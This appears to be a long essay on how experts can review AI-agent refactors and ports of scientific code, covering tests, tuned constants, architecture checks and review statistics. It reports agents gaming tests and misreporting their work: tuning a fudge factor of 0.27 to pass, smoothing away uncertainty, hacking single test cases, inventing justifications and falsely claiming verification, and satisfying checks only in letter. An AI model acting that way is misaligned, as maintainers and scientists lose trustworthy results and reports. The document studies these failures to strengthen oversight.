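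Setting α to 0 pushed errors above 1% in outputs without the redshift distortion, even though those outputs had matched the reference much earlier. Nguyen took this to mean that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere. This part of the calculation still used uniform blurring, although the agent had corrected the rest. Moving it into the new loop over angles took three lines of code. All nine outputs then passed with no tuned number, 50 minutes after the fudge factor was introduced.

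Rerunning the program would have used the same wrong formula and given the same answer. Barnes proposes a six-level scale for how well researchers document and reproduce AI-assisted work, but notes that it does not measure the accuracy of the results.

### One project and one supervisor

Nguyen classified his own interventions, partly from memory. The development log does not show who proposed each fix, and the session transcripts had been deleted by the time he checked. A second pass through the log matched his classification of the level of intervention for 12 of the 15 issues, but it was not an independent review by another person. He also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the record has no cases in which his intuition misdirected an agent that was making progress.

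He argues that the supervision rules mattered more than the model's ability, but a single project with one set of rules cannot show which mattered more. The written rules also failed at the decisive moments. The ban on fudge factors did not prevent one of 0.27, and the changelog accurately recorded 33 sessions without revealing that they were making no progress. Having a physicist look at the problem worked, but that is harder to copy into another project than a rule.

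Newer models may need less of this help, but the best evidence against assuming so is *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study ran eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. In all eight combinations, the agents seldom questioned whether their approach was sound. An AI judge labelled most of the 800 runs, and Fei and colleagues treat the labels about an agent's reasoning as less certain. The agents also worked without a supervisor, so the results are little evidence of how these models respond to a hint like Nguyen's.

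A second physicist had a similar experience with a single model. In a March 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Harvard professor Schwartz described supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation. The agent adjusted parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the error. It also dropped one source of uncertainty because the resulting band looked too wide, then smoothed the curve. The central formula was wrong because the agent had carried it over from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to confirm the fault, but the agent fixed it after one specific instruction.

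### What does each new constant stand for?

A reviewer can ask for the source of every new number in a change. Acceptable answers include a derivation, a measured value, or, as in the FESOM2 team's rule, a file and line in the reference program.

In a port or refactor, nearly every number in the new code should come from a line in the old code. A script can list the numbers that appear only in the new version, which leaves the expert a short list to explain. Some will be harmless, such as array sizes, but a value like 0.27 in a physical formula would stand out.

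A fitted number can be legitimate. Climate models contain many constants that scientists have tuned to observations, and the theory behind CLAX-PT also has free parameters. Each represents a known effect, such as the influence of small-scale physics that the calculation leaves out. The reviewer needs to know what a fitted number represents, which data determined its value, and who decided to fit it.

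Nguyen recommends setting each tuned number to a boundary value, such as 0, and rerunning the comparison automatically before every commit. This shows how much the result depends on the number, but not whether the theory justifies including it. Removing a legitimate coefficient would also spoil the agreement, so someone who knows the theory still has to interpret the test's outcome.

The agent's explanation also needs checking. Schwartz found that Claude wrote plausible justifications for coefficients it had never derived, and sometimes claimed to have verified results when it had not. Asking whether the value 0.27 appears in CLASS-PT is safer than asking whether it is reasonable, because a text search can confirm the answer.

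### Does the result hold away from the tested point?

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 1 + 0.5x², but an agent has written 1 + ax. The only test is at x = 1, where the right answer is 1.5. The agent tries different values of a, finds that 0.5 works, and the test passes. The code now calculates 1 + 0.5x:

| x | True value | Code | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.405 | 1.45 | +3.2% |
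| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.605 | 1.55 | −3.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −33% |

The match at x = 1 is exact, so tightening the tolerance there would not help. A test at x = 2 exposes the mistake, but some other points would miss it. The wrong formula is also exactly right at x = 0, and at x = 1.02 it gives 1.51 when the true value is 1.5202, which passes a 1% limit. The test points have to cover the range scientists will use.

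An agent that can see the extra tests may tune the code to pass those too. If it is free to change both numbers in the formula, it can replace 1 + 0.5x with 1.5x, which gives the right answers at x = 1 and x = 2 but gives 4.5 at x = 3, where the true value is 5.5. The cases held back from the agent should therefore include other values of x. The maintainer should also be suspicious when the number of tuned constants approaches the number of tests.

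The rate of change can reveal an error even at the original point. At x = 1, the true value rises at a rate of 1, but the code's value rises at only 0.5. Running the reference at x = 0.99 and x = 1.01 is enough to show the difference. This check is especially important for a program like CLAX-PT, whose users need the rate of change to fit their models.

In practice, x might be a cosmological parameter, a latitude or, as with the wrong constant in the FESOM2 port, a time step.

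The CLAX-PT case is weaker evidence for varied tests than it first appears. Nguyen says that 0.27 would give wrong predictions for any other set of cosmological parameters, but he gives no figures. He also says that tests at other parameters had been in place from the start but did not catch the error, and he does not explain why.

In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) reports a clearer gap in the testing of CLAX, the larger program that CLAX-PT builds on. For a while, the agent tested its code with only one set of parameters, which greatly reduced the number of bugs the tests could find. The finished program agreed with its reference to within 1% across its main outputs, though not in every regime. Mishra-Sharma, who is not a cosmologist, writes that the agent spent hours on bugs a cosmologist would have spotted instantly.

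### Do limits, units and conservation laws hold?

Many complicated formulas must reduce to a simpler one in a special case. In CLAX-PT, setting the growth rate f to 0 removes the distortion along the line of sight. The average over directions should then equal the undistorted result, and both measures of variation with direction should be 0. A reviewer can check this without reference output.

The faulty structure should pass this test, because blurring is uniform when f is 0. If the errors appear only when f increases, the fault must lie in how the code handles the motion of galaxies. The early CLAX-PT results also suggested this, since the undistorted outputs matched the reference while all six multipoles failed.

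Some formulas pass a limit check only because of how they are written. In Schwartz's project, the agent used a product of two factors, which gave the expected result when one factor was 1, but the formula was wrong. A limit check is useful only if it tests the part of the calculation that is in doubt.

Checks of units and overall size catch errors like the extra *h*, where a curve has the right shape but the wrong height. Conservation laws, like the energy budgets in the NICAM port, can also expose a fault, even without a reference. An expert has to choose these checks but often does not have to run them. Schwartz had to tell Claude which standard checks to make, and each one revealed bugs. Claude did each in about five minutes, and he estimates that a student who did not know the method might need two weeks.

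### Has progress stalled?

The 33 lost sessions did not look like a failure while they were under way. The agent tried something new each time, recorded it properly and often improved one of the outputs. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) saw agents drift into side explorations even after setting out a plan. This agent kept to its plan, but the plan itself was flawed.

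The maintainer can detect such a stall by recording the error in every output after each session. If the largest error has stopped falling and keeps moving from one output to another, each fix is probably reducing one error while increasing another. Nguyen now calls for human review after about five to ten sessions without steady improvement. He estimates that this rule would have flagged the problem around session 30 instead of session 56.

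Once an agent has clearly stalled, telling it to try harder may make things worse. Mishra-Sharma describes a loop that sends an agent back to work whenever it claims to have finished, until it meets an accuracy target. This helps when an agent stops too early. But if the code's structure is wrong, the agent can meet the target only by redesigning the code or by finding another number like the 0.27.

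It is better to ask the agent to list the assumptions built into the current structure, along with the alternatives it has already seen in the reference code. For CLAX-PT, the list should have included uniform blurring, and a cosmologist could probably have picked that out in minutes. Nobody has tested this approach on a stalled agent, but it takes little effort and lets the expert review a page of assumptions before reading any code.

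### Where a refactor needs less of this review

CLAX-PT was new code that had to match a reference to within 1%, which left room for a tuned number. A refactor that has to produce identical output leaves almost none, because a correction like 0.27 would fail a bit-for-bit comparison unless it reproduced the old result exactly. The maintainer can therefore skip most of these questions for changes that pass such a comparison, provided the test runs the changed code. They still apply to any change that is checked only by a tolerance or a statistical test.

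In *galpy with differentiable, accelerated backends*, Bovy (2026) divided the work in much this way. He maintains galpy, a Python library for the motion of stars in galaxies, and had Claude extend it to run on GPUs and calculate derivatives. Before the agent wrote any code, he set the rule that existing calculations must still give byte-for-byte identical results. For each pull request, checksums compared the output with and without the change, and any intended difference needed approval. One approved change fixed an error in the old code, which had been drawing random stellar velocities with an average that was off by a few per cent. The new functions, including the derivatives, had no existing tests, so Bovy and the agent had to write tests for them.

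## Reviewing architecture and enforcing design constraints

A refactor can reproduce every old result and still leave a program harder to change. This nearly happened to Apache SkyWalking, a nine-year-old open-source platform for monitoring software. In *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project*, a SkyWalking maintainer describes replacing the engine that compiles expressions in the platform's own small languages. Working mainly with Claude Code, the maintainer changed about 77,000 lines in five weeks. The same work was estimated to take five to eight months without agents.

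The maintainer tried giving the agent exact inputs and expected outputs and leaving the rest to it. The resulting code passed its tests, but in places it used a hack to handle a single test case or ignored the patterns the rest of the program follows, so other contributors could not have extended it. A test framework ran more than 1,290 expressions through both the old and the new engine and required identical results, to expose hacks that worked only for the specified cases. The maintainer also reviewed how the new code reached its results, because code can produce correct output without fitting the design.

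Approving a plan in advance did not prevent the problem. When the agent met an obstacle that conflicted with the plan, it improvised a workaround without mentioning the conflict. The maintainer regularly had to cancel the task, correct the plan and start again.

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often maintainers would reject code that passes its tests. Four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Most of the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and did not reveal who had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR used 68% instead of 100% as the baseline for the models. Even after that adjustment,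 the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the refused patches did not resolve the issue, and others broke unrelated code. Many worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and later models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback. The original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. An invasive refactor changes more, which gives an agent far more chances to ignore a convention, but the maintainer can send the work back for revision.

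### Nine questions about structure

Many structural faults show up where routines connect: in declarations, argument lists, the main loop, communication calls, and the code that reads and writes files. An expert can read these parts even when the whole change is too long to review. The questions below cover the faults that an invasive refactor is most likely to cause. `heat` and `rain` again stand for routines in the toy weather model.

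| Question | Failure it prevents | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns each array, and for how long? | A routine keeps a pointer to memory that another routine has freed | Short run under a memory checker |
| What shared state remains? | Two simulations in one program overwrite each other's data | Search for saved and global variables |
| Do routines still run in the right order? | `rain` uses the temperature from before the heating | Compare logs of calls from the old and new versions |
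| Which parts may depend on which? | Nobody can compile or test `heat` without the whole model | Script that follows dependencies |
| Which interfaces do outsiders use? | Users' scripts and settings files stop working | Compare lists of public names, arguments and settings |
| Do all processes take part in each exchange of data? | The run hangs, or neighbours calculate different values | Runs on several different numbers of processes |
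| Can the new version read old files and continue a run? | A variable returns to an outdated value after a restart | Compare an unbroken run with a restarted one |
| What precision does each number have? | A constant loses half its digits | Search for constants with no stated precision |
| Which options do the tests never run? | `rain` reads an array that nothing updates | Compile every option and measure coverage |

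Shared state often survives a refactor in blocks like this one, which builds a lookup table on the first call and keeps it:

```fortran
logical, save :: first = .true.
if (first) then
  call build_table(grid)
  first = .false.
end if
```

Suppose the refactor is meant to let one program simulate two regions with different grids. The second region then gets the first region's table. Either region run alone still matches the old output to the last digit, and the old test suite has no two-region case because the old program could not run two regions. A reviewer who knows the purpose of the refactor would look for blocks like this.

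Parallel faults can be just as hard to see in a test. A sum over all processes works only if every process calls it. If an agent moves the rainfall sum into a branch that runs only where it is raining, processes with dry regions skip the call and the others wait indefinitely. A test on one process still passes, as does a test on eight processes if it rains in all eight regions.

A restart file stores the model's state so that a long simulation can continue after it reaches the computer's time limit. Suppose an agent moves soil moisture into a new structure, but the restart routine still writes the old global array. Runs that start from scratch are still correct, but a continued run reads outdated moisture values. The maintainer can detect this by comparing a 20-step run with a second run that is stopped after 10 steps and restarted for 10 more. The two final files should be identical if the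 same test gave identical files in the old program.

A change of a few characters can introduce a precision fault. In Fortran, `0.1` is a single-precision constant and `0.1d0` is a double-precision one. Dropping the `d0` from `heat` turns 0.1 into about 0.1000000015, and a test with a loose tolerance would still pass.

An agent can gather much of the evidence for these questions by searching the code, but it can't learn there which interfaces outsiders rely on. In SkyWalking, hundreds of installations had dashboards, alerts and scripts that depended on the platform's expression syntax, configuration keys and metric names. Before the rewrite began, the maintainer ruled that the syntax, keys and names had to stay identical and that the compiler's internals could change freely.

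### Letting compilers and scripts enforce the rules

A rule in a specification file works only if the agent follows it or a person notices a violation. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports that software projects often define architectural rules but rarely test them. It cites a study of 395 developers in which most architecture documentation was incomplete, informal or out of date. A maintainer who wants to stop checking a rule by hand has to replace the manual check with an automated one that fails the build when code breaks the rule.

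The compiler is the easiest place to start enforcing design constraints. In Fortran, `implicit none` makes it reject undeclared names, `intent(in)` makes it reject any assignment to a routine's input, and `private` hides everything in a module except the names the module explicitly shares. An agent gets these errors within seconds and can usually fix them without help. Deleting the old temperature array from the toy model also relies on the compiler, which then rejects any code that still uses the array.

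Text searches can enforce bans on specific code patterns. For example, Ho forbids hard-coded 64-bit constants in the computing kernels of Aether.jl, which is written in Julia. In that language, such a constant can silently turn a single-precision calculation into a double-precision one. A search can flag most possible violations, though a person may have to approve a few exceptions.

Counting items can help a reviewer check that a refactor meant only to move them has not lost any. The GAMESS team did this when it compared COMMON blocks with their markers. A maintainer can also count the variables in the restart file, the calls that exchange data between processes, or the options in the settings file. Equal counts can hide one loss and one addition, so comparing sorted lists of names is safer when the names should not change.

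*ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that turns plain-language rules from agents' instruction files into executable checks. In one example, a rule from the code editor VS Code requires general-purpose utilities to sit in the lowest layer of the program. Checking dependency rules like this one requires knowing which files depend on which, so the tool builds a graph of these dependencies and reports any that violate the layer order.

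### From a sentence to a script

Suppose the toy model's specification file contains the rule "Physics routines receive the model state through their arguments." The physics files are in `src/physics` and the global arrays are in a module called `state`, so in practice the rule forbids physics files from using that module. A first version of the check is one line:

```sh
grep -rni "use state" src/physics
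```

This finds `rain`, the routine that the agent forgot and no test runs. But it would miss `use :: state`, which means the same thing in Fortran. It would also miss a physics file that uses a module called `helpers`, if `helpers` itself uses `state`. By default, a Fortran module passes on everything it imports, so the physics file could still read the global arrays. The script has to follow the chain:

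```python
import re, sys
from pathlib import Path

USE = re.compile(r"^\s*use\b(?:[^!\n]*::)?\s*(\w+)", re.I | re.M)
uses = {f.stem.lower(): {m.lower() for m in USE.findall(f.read_text())}
        for f in Path("src").rglob("*.[fF]90")}

def reaches_state(name, seen):
    if name == "state":
        return True
    if name in seen:
        return False
    seen.add(name)
    return any(reaches_state(m, seen) for m in uses.get(name, ()))

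bad = [f for f in Path("src/physics").rglob("*.[fF]90")
       if reaches_state(f.stem.lower(), set())]
for f in bad:
    print(f, "depends on module state")
sys.exit(1 if bad else 0)
```

The script first lists the modules that each file uses. It then traces the direct and indirect dependencies of each physics file until it reaches `state` or has none left to check. If a physics file depends on `state`, the script prints the file's name and returns an error, which makes continuous integration reject the change.

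The maintainer should test the script by planting two violations, one direct and one through `helpers`. The script assumes that each file has the same name as its module, which is common but not universal. It also cannot detect data in COMMON blocks or follow calls to old-style routines that belong to no module. Professional tools miss dependencies too. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a benchmark in which ten dependency checkers found on average 77% of the dependencies in test code.

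At the start of the refactor, almost every physics file breaks the rule, so the check would always fail. The maintainer can save a list of these files and make the script reject only violations in files that are not on it. Each time the agent converts a file, its name comes off the list. The agent can also use the list to see which files it should not copy as examples.

The script's output also helps the agent. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) compared agents that repaired broken architectural rules with and without findings from an external checker. According to its subtitle, this feedback lets cheaper agents make the repairs. Agents without the checker's findings usually edited the code even when the change they were reviewing had no defect. It is therefore better to run the script first and call the agent only if the script finds a broken rule.

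### Constraints that resist a script

*ContextCov* separates rules that a program can verify from those that require a judgment about intent, such as whether one component has taken over another's job. File paths and dependency graphs aren't enough to decide this, so the tool uses a language model and reports only a possible violation. In scientific code, a script can report that the calls to `heat` and `rain` have swapped places, but someone has to know whether the order matters physically. Someone also has to judge whether a new module divides the program where a scientist would expect.

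*An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing whether AI-written programs use PETSc as an expert would. PETSc is a library of more than 6,000 functions for solving large systems of equations on parallel computers. The framework has 14 evaluators. Four are gates that require the program to compile, run to the end, use memory safely and follow basic rules, such as calling `PetscInitialize` at the start and `PetscFinalize` at the end. Two others measure numerical accuracy and speed. The remaining eight assess quality. Two of these use fixed checks to assess error handling and awareness of parallel execution, and six use a language model, sometimes along with fixed patterns, to judge matters such as readability and whether the solver suits the problem.

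Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 each attempted six problems three times. Of the 54 programs, 29 passed the gates. Even among those, no model averaged more than 67 out of 100 for following the library's own conventions. Most of the programs did not wrap their PETSc calls in `PetscCall`, the current way to handle errors. Many used an older form that PETSc deprecated in 2022:

```c
ierr = VecSum(x, &total); CHKERRQ(ierr);   // old form
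PetscCall(VecSum(x, &total));              // current form
```

Both lines calculate the same sum, so comparing results won't show which one was used, but searching for `CHKERRQ` will find the old form. The agents had one attempt and saw no compiler messages. With several attempts they would probably fix more compilation errors, but they would have no reason to change the macro in code that already compiles and runs.

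A second model that judged the same programs gave scores within 1.1 points of the first on average. The scores are therefore fairly stable, but their accuracy is unconfirmed because they have not yet been compared with reviews by independent PETSc experts. Zhang and colleagues use fixed checks wherever a property can be verified directly. This is a sensible rule for maintainers too, because every constraint moved into a script leaves the expert less to judge.

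### What agents do to a design

Agents often restructure code as a side effect of other work. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Refactoring*, analysed 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 agent commits to open-source Java projects. More than a third of the refactorings were in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring. Such commits undermine a plan to keep refactoring apart from changes to the arithmetic, so the specification file should require the agent to commit the two separately.

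Agents and people made similar kinds of refactorings. Changes to the signatures of classes, methods or fields, which often force changes elsewhere, made up 52.4% of agents' refactorings and 54.9% of people's. Edits within a routine, such as renaming a variable, made up 27.6% and 24.4% respectively. Their aims seem to differ more. Removing duplicated code was the purpose of 1.1% of the agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% in an earlier study of Microsoft developers, though the two studies gathered their data differently.

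Horikawa and colleagues found that refactoring by coding agents had little effect on design. They counted design smells, patterns such as circular dependencies that often indicate problems, before and after each refactoring commit. The median change was zero, and the real reductions came from a small subset of commits. Refactorings that changed both a signature and the code behind it shortened classes by a median of about 15 lines, but some of that code may have moved to new classes. OpenAI's Codex produced 89% of the commits, and it is unknown how much people edited them first. The study did not test whether the refactorings preserved behaviour.

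An agent makes more structural changes when a tool points out specific design problems. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, had an agent refactor 24,620 short contest programs twice, once on its own judgment and once with a tool that listed design problems and gave each file a score from 1 to 10. They called a refactoring effective if the score rose and the program still passed tests that the agent could not see.

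| Language | Passed tests, alone | Passed tests, with tool | Effective, alone | Effective, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 62.1% | 59.8% | 17.6% | 42.8% |
| Java | 77.2% | 68.6% | 33.6% | 54.8% |
| Python | 82.4% | 78.7% | 34.4% | 60.3% |

With the tool, the agent split up long routines instead of mostly renaming things. This improved the scores but also broke more programs. The new pieces often exchanged data clumsily, and in Java, warnings about routines with too many arguments rose from 1,080 to 4,825.

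That warning could mislead a maintainer of scientific code. Moving global arrays into argument lists is often the purpose of an invasive refactor, and it necessarily makes the lists longer. The tool would count this deliberate improvement as a fault, and an agent told to raise the score might make the arrays global again. A maintainer who gives an agent such a tool should switch off any warning that contradicts the refactoring plan.

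On poor code, with starting scores below 4.9 in C++, 5.9 in Java and 7.1 in Python, the guided agent also produced fewer effective refactorings than the unguided one. These thresholds are rough because few of the programs scored that low, but old Fortran with long routines might well score below them. The experiment also used a fairly small open model that seldom ran its own code in the few sessions the researchers read. A stronger agent with access to tests would catch some of the breakage. Hagatulah and colleagues used the same score as the agent's target and as their measure of success, so the gains show mainly that an agent can raise a score when it has access to it.

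### Turning each correction into a rule

Some design constraints become clear only after an agent has broken them. Ho's procedure for recording them in Aether.jl starts with a script that runs before every commit and rejects any code change without a journal entry. The entry names the model, quotes the main prompts and describes what the human had to correct and why. While writing the entry, the agent proposes new rules based on the corrections it thinks would apply to future work. Ho approves or rejects each one, and approved rules enter the repository in the same commit as the entry that prompted them.

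In three successive sessions, agents added code that checked the simulation's settings at every time step, although the settings cannot change during a run. After the third correction, Ho made it a rule that all such checks belong in the code that sets up the simulation. A numerical comparison could not have enforced this rule, because the results would have been the same either way.

The project also keeps a design document for each module that records the alternatives Ho rejected and why. Agents kept proposing plausible ideas that had already failed, such as filling the halo one direction at a time instead of sending the corners and edges explicitly. An agent in a new session can read the document and avoid proposing the rejected ideas again.

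Ho doesn't report whether repeated mistakes became rarer, and the procedure has been tried on only one new program, with one developer. The script checks only that a journal entry exists, so an agent could pass with a useless one. Still, the method adds little work, because the maintainer has to explain each correction to the agent anyway. In an older program, it could also record knowledge that the maintainers have never written down.

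### Too many rules, and rules followed only in letter

A project that adds a rule after every correction soon has a long list, which takes up space in the agent's context window. Ho limits the file loaded in every session to 150 lines. Seven other files, about 300 lines in total, cover topics such as naming, testing and kernel writing, and the agent's software loads each one only when the agent edits a matching part of the code. Once a script enforces a rule, the maintainer can shorten or delete the written version and put the explanation in the script's error message, which the agent sees when it breaks the rule.

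Rules can also contradict each other. "Do not change any argument list" and "pass the model state through arguments" are both reasonable, but no version of `heat` can satisfy both. Unless the specification file states which rule has priority, the agent will choose which to follow, and its choice may differ between sessions. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow engineering constraints, therefore includes composite constraints that define how individual constraints relate. A maintainer can ask an agent to search the rules for conflicts before work starts. The maintainer can then decide how to resolve each one.

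A rule that the existing code breaks is similarly confusing to an agent, because the instructions contradict the surrounding files. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* suggests reading such a rule as a record of the intended design and the work still to do that hasn't been labelled as such. Labelling the rule as a goal and listing the files that don't yet comply removes the ambiguity.

The most awkward case is an agent that satisfies a check and defeats its purpose. To get past the script above, an agent could put every variable of the model into one large structure and pass that to every routine:

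```fortran
subroutine heat(model)
  use model_types, only: model_state
  type(model_state) :: model
  model%temp = model%temp + 0.1d0*model%dt
end subroutine
```

The file no longer depends on `state`, so the check passes, and the results are identical. But the first line again hides which data `heat` uses, and anyone who wants to test it has to build the whole structure. Such a structure can be a reasonable temporary step, as in the FESOM2 port, but it doesn't achieve the rule's purpose. The maintainer could add a second check that limits what each structure may contain, but the agent might get around that too.

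It takes less effort to have an expert read the first two or three routines the agent converts, before it converts the rest. After that, a script can extract the first line and declarations of every changed routine, so the expert can skim those without reading the calculations. The expert would notice within a minute if an argument called `model` appeared in all of them.

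## When line-by-line reading is worth its cost

An expert can skim the declarations of a few hundred routines in an afternoon, but reading every line takes weeks or months. The usual estimates of reading speed come from human-written code. The best known come from a 2006 study at Cisco, which AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product, and the study collected data from 2,500 reviews. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a review covered more than 200 lines. The article recommends reading at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It suggests that a reviewer who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour isn't really looking at the code.

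The company that sold the review software also analysed the data, and nobody knew how many defects each change contained. A blog post by Conley quotes a similar result, that reviewers who read more than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Dense numerical code probably needs a slower pace than a teleconferencing product, so 200 to 400 lines an hour is a reasonable range for planning.

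### The hours in a full reading

At that pace, one person would need this long to read the new code from four of the projects described above:

| New code | Lines | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Hours at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAX-PT, the cosmology module | 2,100 | 5 | 11 |
| FESOM2 in C | 20,000 | 50 | 100 |
| NICAM in C++ | 35,000 | 88 | 175 |
| GAMESS, twelve converted files | 55,916 | 140 | 280 |

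An expert working in two one-hour sittings a day would need 70 to 140 working days to read the GAMESS files. Comparing each line with the original roughly doubles the time, because the expert has to read the old version too. Formal inspections, in which several people prepare separately and then meet, take far more time. According to slides from the University of Maryland (2010), one inspection of 300 to 350 lines takes 20 person-hours, not counting repairs, and many defects still go undiscovered. At that rate, the GAMESS files would take more than 3,000 person-hours.

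The reader would also find few errors. According to AgileConnection, reviewers can expect to find about 15 defects an hour. But the GAMESS conversion had only six wrong lines, so even someone who missed nothing would read for 23 to 47 hours per wrong line, and few people stay alert that long.

IfSQ's *Inspection is 80% faster than testing* cites research from the 1980s in which code reading detected about 80% more faults per hour than testing. But an hour of testing then took an hour of someone's work, whereas a script can now run the GAMESS tests overnight.

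### Why a sample misses rare errors

A maintainer who can't read everything might read a random tenth. If k wrong lines lie in separate places and the reader covers a share s of the code, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

For six lines and a tenth of the code, this is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The chance is lower if the wrong lines are close together, because the reader then tends to see all of them or none:

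| Share read | Hours for GAMESS | Six separate places | Three places | One place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14–28 | 47% | 27% | 10% |
| 25% | 35–70 | 82% | 58% | 25% |
| 50% | 70–140 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

The GAMESS errors were the same mistake made three times in one file, so the column for three places fits best. A reviewer who read one of the twelve files in full, chosen at random, would have had an 8% chance of picking the one with the errors. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* suggests that the errors left after a strict compiler are few, tightly clustered and hard to recognise without understanding the code, though it cautions that one project cannot establish an error rate.

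These percentages also hold only if the reader recognises every wrong line they read. Someone who notices only half of them has a 26% chance of finding at least one of six errors in a random tenth of the code, instead of 47%. The wrong GAMESS declaration was a faithful copy of the original, so a reader comparing the two versions would probably have approved it.

A sample with no errors is weak evidence that the whole conversion is correct. If the conversion contained 28 wrong lines in separate places, a reviewer who read a tenth of it would still miss all of them about one time in twenty.

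Sampling works much better for mistakes that an agent repeats. If an agent makes the same mistake in a tenth of the 225 converted subroutines, reading 22 of them at random will reveal it about 90% of the time, and a text search may then find the other instances. A small sample is therefore worth reading early in a port, while reviewers can still change the agent's instructions.

For rare errors, it is better to choose which lines to read by what they do. In four of the converted GAMESS files, with about 8,000 lines, the agents counted six operations that shift or pack bits. An expert could check all six in minutes, but would have to know already that packed bits are a danger.

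### What projects do with agents' pull requests

Most pull requests from agents get no visible human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of them in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The record shows no review at all for 20,621 (61%). Of the other 12,975, agents alone reviewed 7,625 (58.8%), people alone reviewed 1,316 (10.1%), and both took part in 4,034 (31.1%, which the paper's table gives correctly but its text misprints as 40.34%). In total, the record shows human review on only 16% of the pull requests.

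This doesn't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without comment, which the study counts as no review. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much people evaluated the code.

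Large projects can also dominate a pooled figure. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated rates project by project and found that the median project merged almost nothing without review. Among projects that did skip reviews, the share of agents' changes merged without one was 69% for tests, 41% for refactors and 25% for bug fixes. The teams on these projects seem to consider test changes the least risky, but in scientific code they are among the riskiest.

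Other measures of reviewers' attention are mixed. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap.

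The clearest evidence of change over time comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

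Two measures showed no visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one declined slightly, and in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He et al. warn that both measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The measures work best for products whose failures are visible to customers, and a wrong coefficient in a climate model does not cause that kind of failure.

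The results are also least informative about old code. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

Individual developers also disagree about how much of the code to read. Among the early adopters that Ververs and colleagues studied, Ronacher still reviewed every line he was responsible for in production. Steinberger read little code, but he watched the agent work, stepped in when necessary and tested the result by hand.

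### The argument for ending human review

*The End of Code Review*, a June 2026 essay by Martin Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, goes further than either. Monperrus argues that agents can now serve every purpose of review at lower cost: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes. He calls human review of agent-written code a dead end, because reviewers approve code without real scrutiny when it looks right and passes the tests, and the queue grows as agents get faster. He cites a figure that developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their hours on review, and research at Microsoft concluded that reviews seldom find deep logical errors. He proposes that an independent agent review each change, and that people step in only when agents are uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

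He still reserves some cases for people, including high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. His conclusion adds changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent can access. That exception could cover much of scientific computing, where only a maintainer may remember the reason for a strange constant. But he also lists refactors among the changes that agents can approve alone, and an invasive refactor of an old Fortran program fits both the exception and that list.

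The essay only collects existing evidence. Much of it comes from benchmarks that measure whether an agent can make tests pass, which is a different skill from noticing what the tests miss. When METR asked maintainers to judge patches that had passed such tests, they would have rejected about half.

The claim about careless approval has some support. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Yet AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. Some reviewers evidently do engage with agents' code. Overload is a good reason to reduce how much reviewers read, but not to stop them reading code altogether.

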